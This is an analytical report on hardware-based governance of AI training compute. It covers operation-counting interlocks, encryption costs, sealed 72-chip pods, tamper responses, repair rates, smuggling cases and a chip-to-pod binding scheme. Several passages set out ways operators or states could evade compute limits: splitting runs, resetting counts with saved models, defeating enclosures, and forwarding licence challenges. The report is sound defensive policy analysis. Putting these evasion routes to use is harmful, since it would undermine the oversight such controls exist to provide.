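Governments' rules on training have so far counted arithmetic operations over a whole run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists two thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 317 years to reach the European threshold, but eighteen racks of 72 such chips could pass it in three months, with no single chip doing an unusual amount of work.

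A single chip also has too little information to determine what its operations are for. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator alone may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in both training and inference. If engineers assign consecutive whole layers to each chip, only the chips with the first layers receive the training text, so the others could not apply a rule about training data.

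The surrounding equipment also has limited information about the cluster. According to O'Gara and colleagues, network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices, and a server's main processor may have no information about the wider network. The software that operators use to manage a cluster has information about all of it, but O'Gara and colleagues think this software may be too easy to tamper with.

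Asking the developer is not enough either. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that says 80% of its data centre is answering customers' questions when the whole building is training one model. A company could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes proving that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which other runs did. This requires records that account for all the chips, and someone who can combine those records.

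### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose connecting the guarantee processors of different accelerators through their interlocks, the components on each accelerator's data path. An interlock does not rely on the details of the accelerator's inner workings, so it is easier to adapt to an unfamiliar chip.

Engineers could put the interlock on the accelerator chip itself, on a small chip beside it, in its memory, or in a separate component on the network. The closer it is to the processor, the faster it has to work. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its memory, over three times as much as over NVLink and over 20 times as much as over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads towards the wider network. Ideally, the interlock would read data from a buffer that temporarily holds it in transit, and would control the encryption circuits, while other components handled the rest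 of the networking.

An interlock made by a third party would most likely replace the network card, which handles up to 100 GB per second. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, however, the NVLink cables run from the chips to nine dedicated switches without passing through the network cards. An interlock in the card's place would therefore miss all NVLink traffic between chips in the same rack.

Designers could work around this by building the interlock into the accelerator, which requires the chip maker's help, or by drawing the boundary around the whole rack and treating its 72 chips as one machine. Petrie and Aarne's design allows several accelerators in one enclosure, so it is compatible with the second option. But on the leading racks, that option turns the version of their design that is easiest to retrofit into a pod-level mechanism. They also mention comparing records of what is in different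 accelerators' memories, which might reveal exchanges that the network card cannot detect, although a sophisticated attacker could possibly falsify those readings.

### How interlocks form a cluster

Before the accelerators start work, their interlocks have to establish which devices belong to the cluster and agree on keys. Petrie and Aarne set out seven steps:

1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, which gives each device's identity number and states which devices may send data to which.
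2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either by asking an outside authority for permission or by looking them up in a local table. The authority can attach limits on time or bandwidth to its approval.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
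6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its private key, and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The devices need the slow public-key method only to exchange keys. They then use a much faster method in which sender and recipient share the same key.

If the devices have to query an authority in step 3, the authority learns the size of the cluster before the run begins. It could then estimate the scale of the run without measuring anything. For example, a request for 64,800 chips for 90 days would suggest a run about the size of Grok 4's. The authority could refuse the request or approve fewer chips. Local tables of keys would instead suit states that do not want to ask permission. Each party that monitors the manufacturing could publish its own table, and others could check that the tables agree.

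Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But a compromised device can read everything encrypted with the keys it holds, and can forge data in the senders' names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a fingerprint of what they have sent. This would expose forged data but not stop the eavesdropping.

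Some network switches add up gradients in transit to reduce the amount of data sent. They cannot do this with encrypted gradients unless they hold the keys, so each of these switches would need its own flexHEG protection.

In the worst case, where every device sends data to every other, a cluster of *n* devices must deliver *n* × (*n* − 1) encrypted keys. That is about 4.2 billion keys for 64,800 separate chips, but about 809,000 if the same chips form 900 racks and each rack counts as one device. Real clusters rarely need so many connections, and Petrie and Aarne note that a central service could reduce the work.

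### Counting operations without counting any twice

Once the connections are trustworthy, the interlocks can calculate how many operations may have contributed to a piece of data. Simply adding up totals would count some operations more than once. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and returns its own result with a label saying 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. The error would grow quickly in training, where chips exchange results at every step. If two chips kept adding each other's totals, the count would roughly double with each exchange.

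Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every interlock keep a list with a separate entry for each chip:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it back on.
2. Each interlock gives its accelerator a new session number and a count of zero. It then raises the count as the accelerator works, based on the chip's own counters, the instructions it receives or the power it uses.
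3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts the complete list in front.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own list. If a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

The entries add up to the number of operations that could have influenced the data. The table traces the two chips as A performs 500 more operations while B is working.

| Event | A's list | B's list |
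|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 and A does 500 more | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's list now adds up to 3,500, the correct total. B's adds up to 3,000, which is also correct, because A's last 500 operations did not affect the data B holds.

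Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips takes roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. The list's size could matter more inside a pod that is generating text, where the chips exchange many small messages. A list for 72 chips is about 2 kilobytes, which would add noticeably to a message of 10 or 20 kilobytes. Interlocks could save space by sending only the entries that have changed, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips.

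Long messages cause another problem, because a chip could keep calculating while it sends a message and let the new results affect the end of that message. The counts listed at the front would then be too low. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this to the chip's count. If the chip uses up the allowance, the interlock stops the message, and any incoming data has to wait until the message is complete. The allowance does not build up, because the other interlocks keep the highest count they have seen instead of adding the counts together.

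The method counts everything that could have contributed, which may be more than a regulator wants. If a chip does two unrelated jobs without a restart, the method counts the first job's operations toward the second. If a small model learns from a large model's answers, a strict count would include all the operations used to train the large one. The method could also miss work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts at writing a training example.

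### Data from outside the cluster

A developer could try to reset the count by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the model, and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have the interlocks record the amount and fingerprint of everything that enters the cluster from outside. An auditor could then confirm where the data came from, for instance by checking samples to confirm that people wrote them. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter without an explanation of their source as long as the interlocks tracked the total.

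The alternative to an audit is to delay outside data. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to be at least three months old, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten consecutive runs and more than two years of waiting. Separate clusters secretly training one model in parallel would need to exchange gradients constantly, so Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to slow them down.

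That second safeguard looks weaker as training methods improve. Suppose one training step takes five seconds, and data from the other cluster is then delayed by another five. If the clusters exchange gradients after every step, the run takes twice as long. If they use a method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps, the delay adds just 0.2% to the run. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that better decentralised training could make a cluster's effective size hard to detect.

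Even an accurate count of training operations is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Ansari argues that a developer might reach the same capability with 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶ by letting the model use more computation on each answer. None of the thresholds Ansari lists covers operations during inference.

### Rules that need more than a count

Operation counts are easy to combine because each interlock needs only one number per chip. A rule against a certain kind of reinforcement learning would require far more information. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation as it happens, so that the guarantee processors can record how every piece of data was produced. The processors would check the declarations by recalculating randomly chosen parts of the results. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like each guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of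 the computing power of a chip from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. For 100,000 accelerators, that is a gigabyte per second, or nearly 8,000 terabytes over 90 days, which is too much for each guarantee processor to store. The processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves, and how they could divide it depends on the rule. Petrie and Aarne say the approach needs significant research before anyone can use it.

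### What encryption costs

The cost of encrypting what leaves an enclosure depends on which connections cross its boundary. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte, of which roughly 50 scramble the data and 25 let the recipient check that nobody has altered it. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the share of its computing power that encryption takes is:

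bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection on an H100 | Speed (GB per second) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 | about 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory speed by mistake, but their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB per second.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. With the method Petrie and Aarne have in mind, a dedicated circuit can do most of the calculation before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, and that its NVLink connections would probably need their own. If an interlock were too slow to protect everything, it could check the authenticity of randomly chosen portions with a small fraction of the computation. This would make forgery risky, but anyone tapping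 the cable could still read the data.

### How much traffic a pod keeps inside

A boundary round the whole pod means that traffic between its chips needs neither encryption nor a list of operations. Imagine a pod of 72 chips that each have the H100's 900 GB per second of NVLink and a network card that handles 100 GB per second. At full speed the two kinds of traffic would be:

- inside the pod: 72 × 900 = 64,800 GB per second
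- across its edge: 72 × 100 = 7,200 GB per second

On Petrie and Aarne's assumptions, encrypting the traffic inside the pod would take the computing power of about two and a half H100s out of the 72, roughly nine times as much as encrypting the traffic at the edge, which would take about a quarter of one. Encrypting only at the edge would therefore save around 3% of the pod's computing power, or less if the chips have dedicated encryption circuits.

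NVLink is twice as fast on Blackwell chips and four times as fast in the Vera Rubin rack. If network cards stayed the same, the ratio of NVLink speed to network card speed would rise from 9:1 to 18:1 and then 36:1. Network cards are also getting faster, so the actual increase may be smaller. Suppliers also tend to quote NVLink speeds for both directions combined but network card speeds for only one, and correcting for that would halve all three ratios.

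These figures are maximum speeds, and a pod that runs a complete copy of a model needs only a tiny fraction of the capacity at its edge. In Nvidia's benchmark, 72 GB200s running DeepSeek R1 processed 486,141 tokens per second, which is less than 2 megabytes per second at about four bytes of text per token. The rack's NVLink connections could carry about 67 million times as much. Sending every token in its own 200-byte message would raise the total to only 97 megabytes per second. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart (2024) that also suggest inference needs very little outside bandwidth.

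A gateway that handled one gigabyte per second would have about ten times the capacity needed for those messages, and could load the 610 GB file for Mistral's Large 4 in about ten minutes. Images, video and long documents would require more capacity. Processing prompts in one pod and generating the answers in another would also require more, because the first pod would have to send its key-value cache to the second.

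Training sends far more data across the pod's edge than inference does. If a pod holds a full copy of a model the size of Large 4, its gradients come to 2,100 GB at two bytes each. The pod sends out at least that much in every step and receives a similar amount. With five-second steps, this averages 420 GB per second in each direction, over 200,000 times the flow of plain text in the inference example. A full record of one pod's outgoing gradients over 90 days would take up about 3.3 million terabytes, so a gateway could not realistically keep a complete log of a pod's training, though it could keep one of its conversations.

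Snapshots would be more manageable. Petrie and Aarne, following Shavit, describe a system that copies the contents of memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of each copy in secure hardware. An auditor later asks for the copies, along with the code and data that explain how the model changed between them. A pod has an advantage here because a copy of its memory contains the whole model, while a copy of one chip's memory may contain only a slice. But the model was updated with gradients averaged across all the pods in the run, so the auditor would have to check the other pods' work as well.

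### Adding up the work of many pods

A large training run uses hundreds of pods, so enforcing a rule about the whole run still requires pods to identify one another and combine their counts. They could use Petrie and Aarne's methods, with a gateway in place of each interlock. For 64,800 chips in 900 racks, the list would have one entry per rack and take up about 25 kilobytes, compared with 1.8 megabytes for a list of individual chips. Harack and colleagues also expect enforced encryption of large models' output to work more efficiently at the pod level than at the chip level.

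A gateway cannot count the operations inside its pod. It could estimate them from the pod's electricity use or treat all 72 chips as always running at full speed. For B200s that sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the second method would overstate the work by slightly more than a factor of two. That error may be acceptable for a threshold that is itself a rough proxy for danger, but a developer well below the limit might want a more accurate meter.

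The gateway would also have to cover every network connection out of the rack. An Nvidia rack connects to one network that links it to other racks, a second that leads to storage and the internet, and a third for monitoring the hardware. A gateway on only the first would miss gradients that an operator sent through the second.

Each pod would still depend on the others to send an accurate list with their data. If a compromised gateway removed the list, the next pod would have no record of the work behind that data. A compromised interlock on a single chip could do the same, so moving the boundary from the chip to the pod does not remove this weakness. It leaves fewer devices to protect, but each has access to more of the run.

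O'Gara and colleagues expect the problem to become harder when developers train one model on several clusters, perhaps in different countries. It may be hard even to tell where one cluster ends, and more companies would own hardware used in the run. A list that travels with the data has an advantage here because it works over any distance and route, but every pod along the way needs a gateway that the others recognise. If a run used Nvidia racks in one country and Huawei's much larger pods in another, nobody could add up its operations unless both kinds of gateway used the same format and accepted each other's keys.

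## Tampering and repair in small and large enclosures

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge two drawbacks of enclosing many chips together. An attacker who breaches the enclosure gains access to every chip inside, and the more chips there are, the sooner one will fail. A technician can replace a separately sealed chip without opening its case, but replacing one chip in a sealed rack of 72 means breaking the seal around the other 71.

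There is little evidence on break-ins, partly because makers of secure enclosures keep their defences secret. Failures are much better documented, since companies that train large models often report them publicly.

### How enclosures detect tampering and respond

A tamper-responsive enclosure can detect damage to its walls by measuring the resistance of a conductive mesh or the capacitance of a winding track in the walls. Another approach detects inserted objects by sending radio waves through the enclosure and sensing changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have so far tested their prototype of this approach only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes.

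All these sensors need power, even in transit. Designers can add a battery, and O'Gara and colleagues also suggest keeping the hardware powered throughout shipping, much as carriers keep some goods refrigerated.

Other designs use a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from the enclosure. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in each wall, and a circuit measures them at start-up and converts them into a key. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can't recreate the key it needs to sign statements and decrypt its data. This works without a battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the same circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has the key.

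Losing the key stops an AI chip only if the chip depends on something the key protects, such as its firmware or calibration settings. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single leak of that firmware from the manufacturer could undo the protection on every device.

Seals and cameras are simpler, and most data centres already have cameras. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a way to identify chips, since each application leaves a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare at the next visit. Petrie and Aarne cite evidence that some Cold War seals could be defeated, but they doubt that an operator could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

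Petrie and Aarne compare ways to disable a chip after a break-in. They think charged capacitors that damage the circuits would suit existing designs, whereas one-time switches have to be part of the chip from the start. They see a thin reactive coating that destroys the chip as more experimental.

If an enclosure permanently destroys its chips when it detects tampering, false alarms are expensive. Suppose each enclosure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm every year. Then 7,200 individually sealed chips would have about seven false alarms a year, each destroying one chip. A hundred 72-chip pods would average one false alarm every ten years, and it would destroy 72 chips. The average loss is the same, but false alarms would interrupt work far less often with pods. However, a pod enclosure would probably have false alarms more often than a chip enclosure, because it has a larger wall and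 more sensors.

### What the highest security rating covers

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated Level 4, the highest level of the American security standard FIPS 140. All four came from IBM or Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device.

The rating covers cryptographic processors, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending Levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance hardware and for side channels, through which a chip's power use or timing leaks information. Even an extended rating would show only that a device had passed certain tests, not how much a state would have to spend to break it.

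Rack-sized enclosures may develop for a different reason, to protect AI models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around the systems that process protected models, in buildings with controlled entrances. This shielding is meant to stop outsiders. The owner can open the door, so a licensing scheme would need to add sensors that the owner cannot switch off.

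### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Seventy-two of them would give off about 86 kilowatts, and the rack's other equipment adds to this. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts a complete GB200 or GB300 rack at roughly 120 to 140 kilowatts and lists liquid cooling as mandatory.

For a single chip, the designer can run the protective wall between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. The wall then has to be very thin and conduct heat well, which leaves little room for sensors. The solid copper casing described earlier would leave a 1,200-watt chip of the same size more than 70°C hotter than the room. Alternatively, the designer can enclose the cooling plate too and bring liquid in through the wall. Water that warms by 10°C carries away about 42 kilojoules per litre, so a 1,200-watt chip would need about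 1.7 litres a minute.

A server tray can use air cooling if its chips run cool enough, but the air needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to sense whether anyone has changed the foam's shape.

Cooling is easier for a sealed rack than for separately sealed chips, because the rack needs fewer openings. A full rack needs about three litres of water a second, which can all pass through one inlet and one outlet, whereas 72 sealed chips with their own pipes would need 144 openings. Designers could also keep a closed loop of liquid inside the rack and transfer the heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the boundary. However, a leak inside the rack would be another reason to open it. Cooling is not a problem for a building-sized enclosure, because the data centre's ordinary cooling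 system already carries the heat outside.

### What an attacker pays

Suppose an attacker wants *N* working chips without a licence, each enclosure holds *k* chips, and defeating one enclosure costs *B(k)*. The total is:

(*N* ÷ *k*) × *B(k)*

For a pod to protect its chips as well as separate cases do, *B(k)* must be at least *k* × *B(1)*. For example, a rack of 72 chips would have to be at least 72 times as expensive to defeat as a single case.

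Suppose, with invented prices, that defeating a single-chip case costs $5,000 and defeating a pod costs $100,000. An attacker would pay $36 million to defeat the cases of 7,200 chips, but $10 million if the same chips were in 100 pods. The attacker would pay 72% less even though each pod costs 20 times as much to defeat as a case. The two totals would be equal at $360,000 per pod.

It would be difficult to make the rack 72 times as strong. An enclosure with the same shape as another but 72 times the volume has only about 17 times the surface area. With the same budget per chip, a builder could therefore spend about four times as much on each square metre of wall. But an attacker needs only one way through, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger surface has more room for flaws.

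The simple formula leaves out costs that can narrow the gap. The table adds some of them to the example one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Assumption | Cost with separate cases | Cost with 72-chip pods |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating the enclosures only | $36 million | $10 million |
| Finding a method costs $50 million | $86 million | $60 million |
| Each chip also has an internal lock that costs $4,000 to defeat | $65 million | $39 million |
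| Half of all attempts destroy the contents, and chips are worth $30,000 each | $288 million | $236 million |

In the last case, the attacker has to start with 14,400 chips and loses half of them. The lost chips cost $216 million under either design, far more than the break-ins. A tamper response that works half the time therefore protects a pod more than a wall that costs several times as much to break through.

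Finding a method might also cost more for pods. If an attacker ruined 20 enclosures while practising, the lost chips would cost $0.6 million with separate cases and $43 million with pods. This gap would more than offset the $26 million difference in the first row. However, an attacker might be able to practise on cabinets filled with broken or obsolete chips.

Once an attacker has developed a tampering method, it can be used on every enclosure of the same design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest mixing several designs, so that one method works on only a fraction of the chips. They also note that AI chips have a working life of about three years. If the next generation fixes the flaw, the attacker has to develop a new method.

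The risk of being caught can matter more to an attacker than any of these costs. If each break-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, an attacker has about a 90% chance of defeating 100 pods unnoticed, but less than a 0.1% chance of defeating 7,200 separate cases. To deter the attacker equally, each pod break-in would need about a 7% chance of discovery. That may be achievable, since a camera is more likely to catch someone dismantling a rack than carrying off a single chip.

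Pods also give inspectors fewer seals to check. Suppose an operator has tampered with 72 of the 7,200 chips. An inspector with time for 100 checks could examine every pod and would find the tampered one, provided its seal worked. With separate cases, the same 100 checks would have about a 64% chance of including a tampered one. So if tamper evidence is enough, pods may be as good as separate cases or better. If the licence has to bind an owner who doesn't mind being caught, only the cost of the break-ins matters, and separate cases are clearly better unless pods are far stronger.

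### The standard each adversary calls for

How strong an enclosure has to be depends on who might attack it, how many chips they need and whether they care about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from the CNAS report: attackers who spend little and strongly prefer to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and those who spend heavily and don't care about being discovered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead sorts attackers into companies, well-resourced groups and states. The table combines these categories with the scenarios that Petrie and Aarne describe.

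| Attacker | Enclosures to defeat | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Company evading domestic rules | A few, in secret | Signed firmware, seals and random inspections |
| Well-resourced group outside government | Some, in secret | Physical and side-channel protection, as in payment terminals |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | Many, in secret | Tamper evidence that withstands experts, plus inspections and intelligence |
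| State openly leaving a treaty | Thousands, with no need for secrecy | Tamper response that disables the chips |
| Thief stealing a model | One | Rapid erasure of keys and data |

Companies are easier to deter than states because any employee who knows about the tampering might report it. Still, Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests. A treaty-breaking state could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering, and might have helped design the enclosure.

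A larger enclosure can be the better choice against an attacker who wants to steal a model. The attacker needs only one copy, so they pay *B(k)* once, and the number of chips inside matters only if it makes the enclosure stronger.

The main disagreement is whether physical attacks can be repeated on a large scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. It therefore recommends a standard like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear sites, where tampering may be possible but should leave evidence. The paper describes a flaw planted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run. It also argues that the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's embedded security blocks are probably too few to include side-channel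 protection.

Petrie and Aarne think a state might be able to develop a systematic process for tampering with devices, depending on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per device. There is some precedent for altering hardware in quantity. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Those cards had almost no defences, but the reports show that such work can be profitable.

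The argument that such attacks don't scale is also much weaker for pods. An attacker who wants 100,000 chips has to defeat 100,000 enclosures if each chip has its own, but only 1,389 if each rack is enclosed as a unit. A government that relies on this argument should either seal the chips separately or put a lock in each one.

### How often a pod needs repair

The best-known data on hardware failures come from Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used older machines. Petrie and Aarne report 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and hardware caused 78% of the unexpected ones. More recent figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 55 days on 504 B200s. The table converts these figures to annual rates, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU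 job.

| Source | What it counts | Per chip per year | Per 72 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All interruptions | 20% | 14 |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | All interruptions | 10% | 8 |
| Same job | Faults in the GPU and its memory | 3% | 2.4 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | All failure events | 22% | 16 |

The last row is based on only 17 events, so the true rate could easily be 50% lower or higher. The figures also come mainly from servers with eight GPUs. A liquid-cooled rack has many more parts in one enclosure, and its failure rate may differ.

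Many interruptions can be fixed without new hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites two very different estimates. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while in a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Modern GPUs can also confine some memory errors to one program, which crashes while the chip stays usable. That matters because memory caused 23% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, three times as many as faults in the GPU's computing circuits.

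That pattern may not hold everywhere. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large system with several types of Nvidia GPU, and found memory over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. The GPU System Processor was the most failure-prone component. Petrie and Aarne list the processors on the AI chip, including this one, among the existing parts that could run governance rules after a firmware update. If the processor crashed often, an operator's hardware might stop even though the operator had followed the rules.

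A reasonable working assumption is that 9% of chips need replacing each year. This is about half the rate of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. A 72-chip pod would then need:

1. 72 × 0.09 ≈ 6.5 replacements a year.
2. 6.5 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.53 replacements in 30 days.

If failures are independent, the chance that no chip fails in 30 days is e^−0.53, or about 59%. Over a three-year life, about 18 of the 72 chips would fail, so a pod sealed at the factory is unlikely to keep working at full capacity.

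The result is sensitive to the fault rate. If only faults in the GPU and its memory counted, at the 3% in the table, the pod would lose two or three chips a year. But that leaves out other hardware, which caused almost half of all interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job and would mostly be inside the enclosure in a sealed rack.

Operators can reduce failures by testing hardware before they seal it. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a small language model, says that fixing recurring faults reduced the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. It also reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A pod opened for repair may therefore need opening again soon, unless technicians replace the whole faulty unit.

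### Spares, shut-offs and supervised repairs

The operator of a sealed pod can include spare chips, leave dead chips in place or have technicians open the pod under supervision.

Spare chips postpone the first time a pod must be opened. If eight of its 72 chips are spares, the pod has about a 79% chance of staying sealed for a year at the assumed failure rate. Raising that to 99% would take 13 spares, or 18% of the chips. Cui estimates that large systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware to cope with GPU failures, so a reserve of this size is not unusual. But a spare in one sealed pod can't replace a dead chip in another. If the chips are sealed separately, the operator can keep one stock for the whole data centre and buy more as needed.

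At the lower rate of 3%, the same eight spares would have about a 70% chance of lasting three years. Better data on failures in 72-chip racks could therefore show whether a pod needs to be opened every year or perhaps only once in its life.

If dead chips are left in place, the verifier has to be sure that they are really dead. At 6.5 failures per pod each year, 900 pods would have more than 5,800 dead chips a year, enough to fill 81 pods. An operator who falsely reported working chips as dead could build up a large hidden reserve. The authority could stop issuing licences for a reported chip, and a switch inside the enclosure could cut its power while a meter confirmed that it was drawing none. The most reliable check would be to use the tamper response to permanently disable that one chip. The operator should try restarting the chip first, because many faults need no repair.

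Sooner or later somebody has to open the pod. A supervised repair might go like this:

1. The pod reports a fault, and the authority suspends its licence.
2. An inspector compares the seals with earlier photographs and confirms that nobody has opened the pod.
3. The operator removes the model and other confidential data from the pod's memory.
4. A technician replaces the faulty tray while the inspector and cameras watch.
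5. The inspector records the identity of each new part and takes custody of the old one, which may still contain usable keys.
6. The inspector applies new seals, the pod generates new keys, and the authority restores the licence.

Each repair gives the operator a chance to pass off tampering as maintenance, which Petrie and Aarne list as a problem that designers must solve. Repairs also take inspectors' time. If 900 pods had no spares, inspectors would supervise about 16 repairs a day. With eight spares in each pod and one planned opening a year, they would supervise two or three openings a day, plus early visits to about a fifth of the pods, which would run out of spares before their planned opening.

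Inspectors would also have to arrive promptly. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during inference, cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month and that many failures needed repair by the supplier. Each such repair to a sealed pod would bring in outside technicians whom both sides would need to trust.

### Switched racks and grids

The effect of a dead chip on a pod depends on how the pod's chips are connected. If one chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack dies, the NVLink switches can still carry data between any two of the other 71. Google links each TPU to its neighbours in a grid, so data may pass through several chips on the way to its destination. A dead chip leaves a hole in the grid, and data that would have passed through that chip has to take another route. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider spares simpler to use in Nvidia's design.

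Even in a switched rack, one failed chip can put working chips out of use because of how software divides the work. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) considers a developer who splits every layer of a model across 64 chips. If 0.1% of all chips have failed, the chance that a group of 64 has no failed chips is 0.999⁶⁴, or 94%. If a single failure stops the whole group, 6% of the hardware is out of use.

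Slow repairs make this worse. At the assumed failure rate of 9% a year, about 0.1% of chips would be out of service at any time if replacing one took four days. If the operator had to wait 15 days for an inspector, that share would rise to 0.37%, and only 79% of the 64-chip groups would be complete. Eight spares in each rack would prevent most of this loss, because the switches could substitute a spare for a failed chip.

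In the largest pods, chips fail too often for a permanent seal. At a 9% annual failure rate, a 9,600-chip Google superpod would lose 864 chips a year, or more than two a day. Technicians would need access every day, so the enclosure would have to be a guarded room, with smaller seals on the equipment inside it.

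## When pods are split up or joined together

A pod licence covers chips as a group, so it depends on the group staying as the authority approved it. But an owner could remove and sell some of the chips, or link several licensed pods into one much larger machine.

### What smugglers move

American prosecutors have recently brought several cases over loose chips and servers. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China and trying to export 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. In December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export H100 and H200 GPUs worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors said workers in US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people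 linked to an American server maker with diverting assembled servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the charges, they used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

A licence check at a pod's gateway would not have affected the loose GPUs, because they were not in a pod. It could have helped with complete servers only if each server counted as a licensed unit and the buyer left the check in place. A check inside each chip would have travelled with the goods in all three cases.

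Even so, the chips would have kept working until somebody discovered the diversion, because a front company posing as a lawful buyer could have requested licences and passed them on. The replicas would have been easier to expose, since a dummy server can't answer a licence challenge, but the smugglers could have forwarded the challenge to the real servers in China.

A chip that reports its location would make forwarding harder. Harack and colleagues describe a method in which the verifier sends the chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. O'Gara and colleagues add that honest owners could use such reports to show that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer.

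These cases are weaker evidence about how smugglers would treat a rack of 72 chips, since A100s, H100s and H200s usually come in servers of up to eight. A smuggler may not need the whole rack, though. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* puts the largest model that fits on one tray of a GB300 rack at 1,920 billion parameters in 4-bit form. A tray has four GPUs, so a rack divides into 18 parts that could each hold Mistral's Large 4. A stolen tray would need power and liquid cooling, and would be slower without the rack's NVLink switches, but it could still be worth stealing.

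### Binding chips to their pod

The obvious remedy is to make chips stop working when someone removes them from their pod. Harack and colleagues mention hardware of this kind but don't specify how it would work. One possible design is as follows:

1. When the pod is assembled, each chip generates a private key and shares the matching public key. The authority signs a list of all 72 public keys, and every chip stores the list.
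2. Every minute, each chip sends a fresh random number to the other 71.
3. The others sign the number and return it.
4. The chip checks the signatures against its list. If too few valid answers arrive in time, it stops.

This would take about 5,000 short exchanges a minute in the whole pod, a trivial load for its links.

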